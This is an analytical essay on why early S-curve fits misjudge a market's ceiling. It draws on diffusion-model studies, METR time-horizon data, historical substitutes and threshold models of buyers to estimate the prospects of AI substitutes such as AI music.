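Estimates of a growth curve's ceiling tend to rise as more data are added. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, refitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when the number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated market size (the ceiling) rose by about 5% and the estimated imitation coefficient fell by about 10%. If that ratio held, each doubling of adopters would raise the estimated ceiling by about 40%.

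They then simulated data from a Bass process, so the model was correct by construction, and found about the same drift. In conditions typical of marketing, the fit could underestimate the market size by 20% and overestimate imitation by 30%. They traced the problem to ill-conditioning, meaning the data held too little information to estimate that many parameters. In tests on six innovations, adding parameters to make the model more realistic increased the drift.

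The estimated ceiling can also fall as observations accumulate. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* used simulations and 12 real data sets to show that the direction of the drift depends on the shape of the true curve. The estimate falls if adoption has a longer late tail than the Bass model allows. A forecaster who doesn't know the shape can't assume that an early estimate is too low.

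Most of the damage comes much earlier in the curve than typical marketing data. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on energy forecasts, simulated 10,000 logistic curves with known ceilings for each stage of growth. Each had 50 yearly readings, with noise of about 10% per reading early on. He fitted them in two ways. One minimises errors in log-odds measured against the unknown ceiling, which suits the noise he had added. The other is ordinary least squares on the raw values, which many forecasters use by default. These are the results when the data stop at 5% of the true ceiling, with a correction that he devised for the log-odds method:

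| Method | Median fitted ceiling, as a multiple of the true one | Middle half of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds fit | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Least squares on raw values | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |
| Log-odds fit after correction | about 1 | 0.6 to 1.25 |

A substitute with 0.5% of a market and a true ceiling of 10% is 5% of the way up its growth curve. Wagenvoort's typical log-odds fit would put its ceiling at 4%. The fits kept underestimating the ceiling until the data covered 30–40% of the curve, and the same bias appeared with other kinds of noise and with an asymmetric S-curve. The median growth-rate estimate, however, was within 1% of the true value at every stage.

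The least-squares fits scatter because the estimated ceiling depends on chance variation in the last few readings. If those readings happen to fall below the trend, a low ceiling reproduces the dip. If they happen to fall above it, the software returns an enormous ceiling, because a ceiling can only slow growth and so cannot reproduce the rise.

Wagenvoort's correction uses the reliable estimate of the growth rate, k, to adjust the ceiling estimate. The forecaster fits a curve to the real data, then simulates many curves with the same k and noise but a known ceiling, and cuts them off at different stages. Fitting the shortened curves shows what fraction of the true ceiling the estimate reaches, on average, at each stage. The forecaster finds the stage that best matches the real data, judged by the distance from the last reading to the fitted inflection point, and divides the original ceiling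 estimate by the average fraction for that stage.

In simulation, this correction removes nearly all the bias. It requires a fair number of readings and noise of the right type and moderate size. Wagenvoort reports failures when noise doubles or readings are few. He applies the method to electric cars and forecasts that they will make up about 70% of new car sales worldwide in 2030, up from about 20% in 2024. That forecast uses 15 yearly readings with noise around four times that of the main simulation, which he says makes the method's validity hard to judge in this case. Published AI shares often have only two or three comparable readings, so the correction is of little use for them.

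Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, built look-up tables from some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gave the confidence as 95% and the number of fits as 40,000. The rule can't be used on very early data, because a share of 0.5% covers half the curve only if the ceiling is 1% or less.

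Even data covering half of an S-curve may be too little if the forecaster doesn't know where the midpoint is. Crozier (2020), in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, generated noisy points from an S-curve and refitted the curve as points were added. The fit was still wrong in the middle stretch, with more than 40 points, and became accurate only once the data began to level off. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) observes that a forecast is much less useful by then because most of the development has already happened.

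### Two opposite errors

A forecaster with only a few early readings can fix the curve's ceiling in advance or let the software estimate it. Letting the software estimate it tends to make the curve flatten too soon. Modis, who estimated that he had done 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits, wrote that a fitted curve will level off "as early and as low" as the procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues found the same in a simulated epidemic, where the fitted inflection point stayed close to the forecast date until the true one arrived. They also found that early ceiling estimates tend towards twice the current level, which is the ceiling a logistic curve would have if its midpoint were the present.

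Real forecasts have failed this way for decades. Sandberg and colleagues list predictions of peak oil production, which analysts have kept placing in the near future while output rose. They also cite a July 2020 paper that forecast 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Bunea and colleagues describe a solar power study using data up to 2006, which concluded that the markets in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK had matured. They note that more than 95% of the solar capacity installed worldwide by the time they wrote was added after 2007.

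METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, with the ceiling estimated from the data. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, within the period the data covered. A later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, is titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. But METR kept adding models until May 2026, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which criticises METR's method, reports that the extended chart still shows an exponential rise eleven months after the supposed inflection point.

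The logistic curve had matched the earlier figures better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The comparison favoured the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise this error, while METR minimised a different one. Ge and colleagues presented the result as a plausible alternative and said it was not a rigorous forecast. Their more elaborate model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology with its own S-curve, gives much the same projection as METR's trend until July 2026, so the data up to May can't test it.

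Fit to past data can't settle disputes over which growth curve is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four reasonable models to METR's data. All four matched the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

A freely fitted ceiling can also be right for one generation of technology and wrong for the next. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives the example of airspeed records, in which propellers, turbojets and their successors each approached a limit before something faster replaced them. Similarly, Ge and colleagues prove that in their model, the product of several S-curves with staggered start times keeps rising steeply until the last curve flattens. An AI substitute's market share might behave this way if a better model restarts growth that had stalled.

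Fixing the ceiling at 100% is the opposite error, because it assumes the conclusion. Fitting a straight line to log-odds does this implicitly. This method gives an odds doubling time of almost exactly one period when applied to the first four readings of the curve with a 5% ceiling in the table above, and the readings lie close to the line. It forecasts 51% for period 10, but the true value is 4.9%. If a forecaster fitted the 90% curve with a free ceiling and the fit put it at twice the current level, the forecast for period 10 would be under 1.6%, but the true value is 47.9%. The four readings are nearly the same in both cases, so the forecasts differ almost entirely because of how the forecaster handled the ceiling.

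### Remedies and their limits

Modis recommends making several fits that weight the data points differently and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, "within reason". This counters the known bias toward low ceilings, but it makes the forecast less accurate if the substitute's share really will level off at 5%. It also did not fully correct the bias in Modis's own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates, which was still 18% too low ten years later.

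Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early ceiling estimate as a bound. The true ceiling is probably higher than the estimate if resistance builds steadily as the share grows, but more likely to be lower if resistance becomes strong while the share is still small. The direction of the error is unclear for AI music, since Deezer already keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations at a share of 1–3%.

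A more ambitious approach takes the missing information from past technologies. Wagenvoort compiled 120 historical growth curves and used their common features as a prior, the starting probabilities that a Bayesian forecast adjusts to the data. In these curves, growth sped up faster than it slowed down, and one asymmetric formula explained nearly 95% of the variance across technologies. The forecasts were well calibrated on past data, meaning that outcomes fell inside the stated ranges about as often as they should.

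Those ranges are wide. For solar power in 2050, the thesis gives a median of about 80 petawatt-hours a year and a 90% interval from 13 to 470, a 36-fold spread for a technology with decades of records. The prior also has a selection problem when applied to a share below one percent, because Wagenvoort kept only technologies whose data covered a complete S-curve. It describes how technologies grow if they grow to completion, and it leaves out those that stalled at one percent or disappeared.

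Expert judgement can fill the same gap. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of Bass-type models, covers a variant, built for markets with little history, that uses experts' degrees of belief directly. The estimated ceiling then depends heavily on those beliefs, and the forecaster should say so when reporting it.

Showing several ceilings side by side is simpler and more transparent. In every row of the next table, a substitute has 0.5% of its market, and its share is currently growing at the same rate, which would double the odds every six months if the ceiling were 100%.

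| Ceiling | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 7.4% | 56% |

After one year, only the 2% ceiling can be distinguished from the others. The 10% ceiling can be distinguished after two years, but 40% and 100% are hard to tell apart until year four. The table therefore shows which differences between ceilings matter for a forecast at each date. Forecasters have to estimate the probability of each row from base rates and from what is known about cost, quality and access, because the curve doesn't provide it.

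Outside knowledge of the growth rate is only limited help in estimating where growth will level off. Sandberg and colleagues sampled five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it, but supplying it also raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19. Both averages also partly reflect the choice of prior, which was uniform from 0 to 2 and therefore centred on the true ceiling.

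### What an early fit is still good for

Some experienced users of S-curves think this pessimism goes too far. Modis regards logistic growth as a natural law of competition for a limited niche. He argues that forecasts with proper error estimates are "neither magical nor useless", and that under natural circumstances "no niche in nature was ever left partially completed". He counts as natural the kinds of events that already occurred during the period the data cover. If rivals launched strong new products throughout that period, another launch is no reason to doubt the forecast, but an unprecedented event is.

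*Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review whose section on logistic curves is by Modis, mentions the contrary view that no estimate of the ceiling can be trusted before the curve reaches its midpoint. Modis points instead to the error tables, which let a forecaster say how large the uncertainty is.

His condition is hard to meet for a new AI substitute. A record of one or two years contains few kinds of events, so a new royalty rule, a court ruling on training data or a ban by a large platform may be unprecedented within it, and any of them could change the ceiling. A niche also has to exist before a product can fill it, and the size of AI music's niche, whether 2% or 40%, is in dispute.

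An early fit does better over short distances because early data determine the growth rate well. As a rough test, someone who fitted the first four readings in the two-curve table without knowing whether the ceiling was 5% or 90% would have two forecasts that differ by 11% one period ahead and 36% two periods ahead. Three periods ahead, the higher forecast is nearly twice the lower. The distance was similar in Wagenvoort's simulations. With data up to 5% of the ceiling, the uncorrected forecasts followed the true curve for two doublings, to about 20%, then fell behind.

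An early fit can therefore support a forecast one or two doublings of the odds ahead, provided that nothing blocks growth and the ceiling isn't already close. If the odds double every six months, that is six months to a year. The earlier forecast that fully AI-generated tracks will reach 10% of streams on Deezer before the end of 2029 needs about two and a half doublings from a share of 2%, which is slightly more than a fitted curve can support by itself.

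## What happened to earlier substitutes that reached one percent

The early part of a growth curve holds almost no information about its ceiling, so forecasters need to look at what happened to other substitutes that once had one percent of a market. In the best-known study, *A simple substitution model of technological change*, Fisher and Pry (1971) fitted a single equation to 17 cases of a new product or process replacing an old one, such as detergent for soap, margarine for butter and synthetic rubber for natural rubber. They assumed that once a substitution has reached a few percent, it will run to completion. If that were true, a forecaster who saw a share of 2 or 3% would only have to estimate when the substitution would be complete.

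### The Fisher-Pry model

In the model, the log-odds of a substitute's market share follow a straight line over time and the share has a ceiling of 100%, so the forecaster has to estimate only the line's slope and starting level. Fisher and Pry measured speed by the time a substitute takes to go from 10% to 90% of the market, which is 6.3 doublings of the odds. In their sample this ranged from about eight years, for detergent over soap in Japan, to 58 years, for synthetic rubber and synthetic fibres. The odds therefore doubled every 16 months in the fastest case and every nine years in the slowest.

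They reported that the equation fitted a wide variety of substitutions "remarkably well", and it did. But a good fit can't test the assumption that substitutions go to completion, because the equation always rises to 100% and the sample consisted of substitutions that were already well under way. A test would have to include products that stalled at a small share, such as 3%.

Some of the 17 substitutions have since reversed. Americans now eat more butter than margarine, and natural rubber still makes up nearly half of the rubber the world uses.

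Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, tested the equation on about 300 cases, treating wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as competing products. They fitted the curves to world data from 1900 to 1920 only, then ran them forward. Fifty years later, after a depression and a world war, natural gas was the fuel that had strayed from its curve, with an error of about 7%. A new energy source grew steadily, taking about 100 years to go from 1% to 50%, so its odds doubled every 15 years.

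But the same data contradict the assumption that substitutions run to completion. Each energy source peaked at 60–70% of the market at most, then lost share to newer ones, and the team had to change the model to allow for this.

Their nuclear power forecast is the most useful part of the study for judging very small shares. Nuclear had about 2% of the world's primary energy (energy counted before conversion losses) when they wrote. They expected 6% in 2000, based on the power plants that companies were building or planning, and assumed that nuclear would grow at the pace of coal, oil and gas. The 6% was about right, but nuclear's share then fell instead of following the growth curve, and it is now about 4%. Coal, which they expected to decline steadily, still supplies about a quarter of the world's primary energy.

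Marchetti and colleagues also noticed that fast early growth usually slows at a share of 2 or 3%. Natural gas in Britain and Belgium kept its early pace beyond that level. They thought West German gas might do the same, in which case they had overestimated how fast it would spread. Similarly, Wagenvoort mentions that a minority of technologies grow faster than exponentially until they reach about 0.5% of their eventual level, and only then settle down. A growth rate measured below one percent may therefore be too high to extrapolate, even if the measurements are perfect.

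### Take-off at 1.7%

Marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied the same question using household goods. They found that sales of a new appliance stay low for years and then jump, on average by more than 400%, rather than rising smoothly from launch as most textbooks described. *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997) dates this take-off for each product by comparing its yearly growth with a threshold. The threshold is lower when sales are already large, because tiny sales can double without a real take-off.

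On average, sales of 16 kinds of product launched after the Second World War took off six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63% of its original level and 1.7% of households owned the product. Products launched before the war had taken 18 years. Looking one year ahead, a statistical model based mainly on price and ownership predicted the year of take-off with an average error of 1.2 years. In a later study of 30 product categories, Golder and Tellis (2004) found that after take-off, sales typically grew by 45% a year for eight years, an almost twentyfold increase, before growth slowed.

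The 1.7% figure is the average ownership at take-off among products that took off, so it doesn't show that a product is safe once it reaches 1.7%. To estimate such a product's chances, a forecaster needs the fraction of products with 1.7% ownership that went on to succeed, which requires counting those that reached 1.7% and went no further. Golder and Tellis also point out that researchers who study how products spread often use data only from take-off onwards, which leaves out products that never took off.

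### Who gets into the record

Suppose 100 substitutes reach one percent of their markets, and 20 of them go on to pass half. Historians write about all 20 of those but only 20 of the other 80, because few people keep collecting statistics on a product that has stalled. In the histories, 20 of 40 substitutes pass half the market, so the success rate appears to be 50% when it is really 20%.

Most of the large data sets work like this to some degree. The best documented is the one in the working paper *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), for which Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues began with 1,362 time series and ended with 120.

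| Step | Series left |
|---|---|
| All series collected | 1,362 |
| At least ten data points before any final decline | 958 |
| Enough early data, and growth past 80% of the fitted ceiling | 457 |
| One series per technology | 155 |
| After removing poor data, near-duplicates and series with no visible levelling off | 120 |

Many of the 290 series that didn't pass the 80% test are technologies that are still growing, so the 290 can't be counted as failures. The test measures each technology against its own ceiling, so a product that levelled off at 2% of its market could pass. Only 42 of the 120 series are shares, and the others are absolute amounts, such as kilometres of railway, with no obvious total to measure them against.

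Wagenvoort writes that the original sources already lean towards technologies that did well. The working paper's finding that forecasts made at 5% of the eventual level are typically right to within a factor of two therefore applies to technologies that followed an S-curve to the end. With data from only the first 1% of the curve, Wagenvoort says, the forecast mostly reproduces the forecaster's initial assumptions.

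The bias also affects data on the products being replaced. In *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, MacRae (2018) found that data on decline are rarer than data on growth, and he ended up with 25 series. He links this neglect to what Everett Rogers, who founded the study of how innovations spread, called "pro-innovation bias".

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn compiled data on around a hundred technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries. They found that countries had adopted technologies on average 45 years after invention, with shorter delays for newer ones. The technologies in their data all became important somewhere, so the data show how much a product's success can vary between places, but not how often new products fail everywhere. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they get a technology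 but falling further behind in how intensively they use it. A one percent share is evidence that a technology has arrived, but it is little evidence of how intensively people will use it.

Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation ecosystems and the pace of substitution*, came closer to an unbiased sample by following every generation of equipment in a single industry. They covered ten generations of the machines that print circuits onto chips. The buyers and the purpose stayed the same throughout, yet one generation became dominant within a year while others took over very slowly.

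A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives 96% as a common estimate of the failure rate for ideas at the start of development. Most of those ideas never reach any market. A substitute with one percent of a large market has already passed the stages where most ideas fail, so its chances of success are much better than 4%. Working out how much better would take a list of every substitute that reached one percent of any market, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

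### Ten substitutes after one percent

The next table is a small replacement for that list. It contains ten substitutes with outcomes as different as possible. The shares are rounded and come from the organizations that usually track them, such as the US Census Bureau for online retail, the Recording Industry Association of America for streaming and the International Energy Agency for electric cars. The dates for digital cameras and desktop Linux are the least certain.

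| Substitute, and the total it is a share of | Reached about 1% | Five years later | Ten years later | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital cameras, of cameras shipped | 1996 | 35% | over 95% | nearly all |
| Music streaming, of US recorded-music revenue | 2005 | 7% | 34% | 84% |
| E-books, of US consumer-book revenue | 2008 | 21% | 13% | 10% |
| Online retail, of US retail sales | 2001 | 3% | 5% | 16% |
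| Plug-in electric cars, of new cars worldwide | 2016 | 9% | not yet known | 25% |
| Solar power, of world electricity | 2015 | 3% | 9% | 9% |
| Nuclear power, of world primary energy | 1974 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Linux, of web use on desktop computers | 2013 | under 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 3D sets, of US television sales | 2010 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Plant-based meat, of US retail meat sales | 2019 | 1% | not yet known | 1% |

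Online retail had 0.6% of US retail sales at the end of 1999, when investors expected it to empty the shops. Its share did grow for decades, but much more slowly than they expected, and didn't pass 10% until about 2019. E-books grew faster, from 1% to a fifth of consumer-book revenue in five years. A forecaster extending that trend in 2013 could easily have predicted that they would reach half the market, but their share has since halved.

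3D television had the fastest start in the table. About 1% of the sets sold in 2010 could show 3D films, and by 2012 it was 23%, so the odds doubled roughly every five months. The last big manufacturers gave up on 3D in 2017. The share had grown so quickly because makers built 3D into their better sets, whether or not the buyer wanted it. It counted televisions that could show 3D, and almost nobody measured how many hours people spent watching it. Extrapolating from the AI share of uploads carries the same risk, because that share also measures supply rather than use.

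Electric cars show how much a technology's share of new sales can differ from its share of products in use. In 2021, plug-in cars were 9% of new cars sold. At the start of 2022, battery-electric cars were only 1.4% of all cars on the world's roads, according to *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (Jung, Schröder and Timme, 2023). The share was 25.3% in Norway and just under 0.2% in Poland. Most of the gap between sales and fleet exists because old cars take time to wear out.

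Jung and colleagues found that the electric car fleet was doubling about every 15 months nearly everywhere. They set the ceiling at the total number of cars and estimated that most cars in Europe would be electric by about 2031. Doubling every 15 months would have taken the world fleet from 1.4% to more than 7% in the three years to the end of 2024. The actual share was about 4%, even including plug-in hybrids, which the 1.4% left out. Electric cars still have some of the strongest growth in the table, but the growth rate measured at one percent overestimated their later growth.

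For solar power, both the shape of the growth and its end point are uncertain. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) argues that wind and solar growth within a country reaches a first peak and then continues in pulses, at a steadier and slower pace of about 0.7 percentage points a year, rather than following a smooth curve. In tests on past data, measures based on this pattern forecast better than fitted S-curves. At 0.7 points a year, a substitute at one percent would need about 13 years to reach 10% and about 70 years to reach half the market.

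Using a method that assumes an S-curve, Wagenvoort estimates that solar is now at anywhere from 0.3% to 14% of its eventual level. Tankwa (2026) argues more generally, in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, that S-curves are regularities in past data, and that using them carelessly turns uncertain and politically contested processes into "stories of inevitability".

### What the ten cases support

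Six of the ten substitutes have at some time passed 10% of their market: digital cameras, streaming, e-books, online retail, electric cars and 3D television. Two, digital cameras and streaming, have passed 50%. Only three, including 3D television, passed 10% within five years of reaching one percent.

Ten cases are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample, six out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and two out of ten with anything from 3% to 56%. The larger problem is that they are not a random sample, so the rate depends on which cases are included. Six of the ten passed 10%, but leaving out nuclear power, Linux and plant-based meat, which people rarely mention in talks about disruption, raises the rate from 60% to 86%.

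A forecaster can allow for forgotten products by guessing how many there are. If there is one stalled and forgotten substitute for each of the ten in the table, the rate for passing 10% falls from 60% to 30%, and the rate for passing half falls from 20% to 10%. But electric cars and solar power may still pass half of their markets, which would bring four of the ten past that mark. A sensible starting range for a substitute at one percent is therefore 30–60% for ever passing 10%, and 10–40% for ever passing half. The lower ends could well be lower still, because they depend on the guess about forgotten products.

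These figures are the chances of ever reaching a given share. The five-year column is a better guide for a forecast with a date. It shows a three-in-ten rate of passing 10%, before any adjustment for forgotten cases.

### Choosing comparisons for a digital substitute

The products in the table have little in common. An AI-generated song or translation needs no factory or new device, so a car or a power station may seem a poor comparison. In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on which features affect how quickly a technology spreads. They assembled 5,990 national records of 130 technologies and kept the 1,750 that fit a logistic curve well. The median technology took 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

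Greene and colleagues found that technologies spread faster when they were small, cheap, simple, standardised and short-lived, and when individuals rather than firms adopted them. AI output has nearly all of these features. But technologies that replaced an existing one spread more slowly than those that did something new, and an AI substitute replaces an existing product by definition. No combination of features they tried explained more than 32% of the variation in speed, so technologies with similar features can still spread at very different speeds. Because they measured each technology against its own ceiling, their results apply to speed, not final share.

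Adner and Kapoor argue that a new technology takes over quickly if everything it depends on already exists and the old technology has little room to improve. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *What makes emerging technologies click*, Kapoor gives the example of hybrid cars, which grew faster than battery-electric cars because drivers could keep using petrol stations. Inkjet printers replaced dot-matrix printers quickly, whereas high-definition television took decades.

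Four substitutes in the table come close to being digital products that run on devices people already own or were buying anyway. Streaming ended up at 84%, online retail at 16%, e-books at 10% and Linux at 4%. That range is nearly as wide as the whole table's, so removing the hardware obstacle speeds up a substitute's start but doesn't make it predictable how large its share will get. Linux ended up at only 4% even though it is free, it runs on ordinary computers, and many programmers prefer it, because most people keep whatever system came installed.

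It helps to use more than one comparison group and report the range of estimates. AI music may be most like e-books, since people choose item by item and can go back at any time. Code and translation are more like a newspaper photo department's move to digital cameras, since a firm chooses once for many people and then builds its routines around the choice. A forecaster who can't decide between the two should report both estimates, not just their average, because the estimated chance of passing half the market is several times higher with one than with the other.

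### Whether AI spreads faster

Many people think all of these comparisons are too slow for AI, and a long trend towards faster adoption supports them. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, the telegraph took almost 80 years to reach its peak, the landline telephone took 60 years to reach 80% adoption, colour television took 15 years and social media 12. In Greene and colleagues' data, the time from 10% to 90% fell from 44 years for the oldest technology, first sold in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, first sold in 2011.

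*New Product Diffusion Acceleration* also found that newer products spread faster, in a sample of 31 consumer durables. A product that reached 5% of American households in 1946 took 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. At the rate of acceleration the study measured, a product that reached 5% in 1980 would have taken about seven years. Some of this trend may come from selection, as Wagenvoort warns, because a data set of completed curves can include a recent technology only if it spread quickly. But the trend also appears in studies of older products that have had time to finish spreading, so selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

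AI is spreading faster still. A regular survey of American adults by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The personal computer had reached about 20% three years after IBM launched its first model. On GitHub, the odds that an AI agent had started a pull request doubled about every three and a half months in 2026. If that lasted, agents would go from starting 10% of pull requests to 90% in under two years, compared with 7.2 years for the fastest technologies in Greene and colleagues' data.

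Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that such figures mislead. They think how fast a technology changes work depends on how fast people, firms and regulators can reorganise, and that better models do little to speed this up. The usual precedent is the electric motor. It supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and passed half only around 1920, because owners gained little from it until they rebuilt factories laid out around a steam engine.

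Respondents to the survey by Bick and colleagues spent only 5.7% of all working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. At that rate, the odds (hours spent using AI divided by hours spent without it) double about every 18 months, which is roughly the early pace of plug-in electric cars and music streaming. Results from business surveys depend heavily on the question. Just under 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau in autumn 2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services. The figure jumped to about 17% when the bureau changed the question to cover any business function.

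Much of the dispute disappears once both sides say which total they are measuring AI's share of. AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies by the number of people who have tried it, which is cheap to do on a phone they already own. By hours of work, the 2025 figures put it among the faster technologies of the past twenty years, but not exceptional. Pull requests measure supply, but they are still the exception that the institutional argument has most trouble explaining, because the change happened inside working organisations within months. Software firms may be the easiest case for AI, because their work was already digital and tests can check much of it automatically.

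A forecaster who expects AI to spread three times as fast as streaming did should predict earlier dates, but has no reason yet to raise the chance of AI passing a 10% or 50% share, because none of this evidence links speed to final share. 3D television grew faster than anything else in the table and was gone seven years after it reached one percent.

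## Estimating the ceiling from cost, quality and access

The records of past substitutes leave a wide range of possible ceilings for a new one. A forecaster can narrow this range by finding out what keeps the remaining buyers from switching and whether that is likely to change.

Hybrid corn is good evidence that profitability can explain where adoption levels off. American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the 1930s, and it yielded about 15–20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere. But Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that its ceiling varied widely by region. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100% of corn land in most of the Midwest's Corn Belt and were heading for 70–80% in the South. In western Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota they had levelled off at 30–60%. Yields there were low and erratic, so an extra 15–20% was often not worth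 the price of the seed. Two measures of profit, the extra yield per acre and the acres of corn per farm, explained much of the variation in ceilings.

Griliches was mostly explaining ceilings that farmers had already reached, which is easier than forecasting them. He also warned that the ceilings would move as seed companies bred better hybrids, and nearly all American field corn is now hybrid. A ceiling estimate therefore needs a date and a guess about how good the product will be by then.

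### Why some buyers switch before others

One explanation for slow adoption is that people take time to hear about a new product. The economist Edwin Mansfield proposed in 1961 that they learn about it from those who already use it, as imitators do in the Bass model. In his account, growth stops only when every potential buyer has adopted the product, so a small share is just an early stage.

The other explanation is that buyers differ. The economic historian Paul David developed it from the case of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) reports that two American inventors patented reapers in 1833 and 1834, but farmers bought few until the mid-1850s. David argued in 1966 that most farms had been too small to justify buying one. A reaper costs the same to own however much grain it cuts, while the wages it saves grow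 with the acreage. If it costs $20 a year and saves 50 cents in wages per acre, it saves money only on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. If wages rise until it saves 80 cents per acre, the threshold drops to 25 acres, and farmers with 30 acres start buying reapers even though they have learned nothing new.

David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, writes the share of adopters as

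D(z\*) = 1 - F(z\*)

where z\* is the threshold size and F(z\*) is the fraction of farms smaller than that. The share rises only as the threshold falls, so it can stop anywhere. David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, concludes that adoption could stay incomplete even if everyone received full information at once and for free. Firms pay different prices for materials and credit, have different commitments to their staff, and own old equipment that still works.

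Historians have disputed the reaper case. Alan Olmstead objected that farmers shared reapers, so the acreage of a single farm was the wrong measure, and that the crude machines of the 1830s had improved greatly by the 1860s. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers, helped by local markets for reaping services. *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (Pomfret, 1976) applied David's model to the full range of farm sizes and reproduced the S-curve, but better reaper design explained more of it than farm size or prices did. The idea that buyers have thresholds survives these criticisms, but a forecaster can misjudge the threshold, for instance by assuming that a firm without AI skills can't become a customer when it could hire a supplier who has them.

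Past sales may not reveal which explanation is right. Niculescu, Shin and Whang (2012) show that several combinations of buyer awareness and buyer differences can fit the same subscription record but predict different future subscriptions. For AI substitutes, lack of awareness is probably the weaker explanation, since most American adults have already used generative AI. But someone who has used a chatbot may still not know that an AI service could do a particular job.

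### A small share as the tail of a distribution

Suppose each buyer switches to an AI substitute once its quality for its price passes a personal threshold, and all buyers buy equal amounts. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, then

share = Φ((q - m) / σ)

where q is the substitute's quality for its price, m is the average threshold, and σ is the standard deviation of the thresholds, a measure of how much buyers differ. Φ(x) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations from the average. Economists call this a probit model. A share of 0.5% means that q is 2.58 standard deviations below the average threshold, so the current customers are the far tail of the bell curve.

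The table shows what happens as the substitute improves. The second column uses the normal distribution, and the third uses a logistic distribution, a bell curve with the same standard deviation but heavier tails. In the last column, 80% of buyers refuse AI at any quality, and the other 20% have normally distributed thresholds that vary 0.7 times as much as in the second column.

| Improvement, in standard deviations | Normal | Logistic | 80% refuse AI |
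|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | 28% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 66% | 54% | 20% |
| 4 | 92% | 88% | 20% |

Under a normal distribution, the same improvement that raised the share from 0.5% to 6% later raises it from 28% to 66%, because the substitute has reached the densest part of the distribution.

The population with many refusers looks just as promising at first, matching the normal case at 6%, but it runs out of willing buyers and stalls at 20%. It also matches the logistic case at 16%, but the logistic case goes on to 54% after the next improvement.

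Even without refusers, growth in the log-odds can slow under steady improvement. With a normal distribution, the first standard deviation of improvement produces 3.6 doublings of the odds, the second 2.7 and the third 2.3. A forecaster could mistake this slowdown for a low ceiling.

Fast early growth is ambiguous too. David shows that a particular bell-shaped distribution of farm sizes, combined with an adoption threshold that falls at a steady percentage rate, produces an exact logistic curve. The curve's growth rate, k, equals the threshold's rate of decline multiplied by a number that is larger when buyers are more alike. A high k may therefore mean that the product is improving quickly, or only that its first customers are similar, as they would be in a niche.

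Two market shares and the change in cost between them can give a rough estimate of the standard deviation of buyers' thresholds, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose AI's share of product photographs for online shops rose from 0.5% to 2% while the full cost of an AI photograph halved and its quality stayed the same. On the normal curve, that halving moved AI 0.52 standard deviations. If later halvings move it as far, AI needs almost four more to reach half the market. But if someone has to check every picture, and the checker's wages allow only two more halvings, the share will level off at about 16%.

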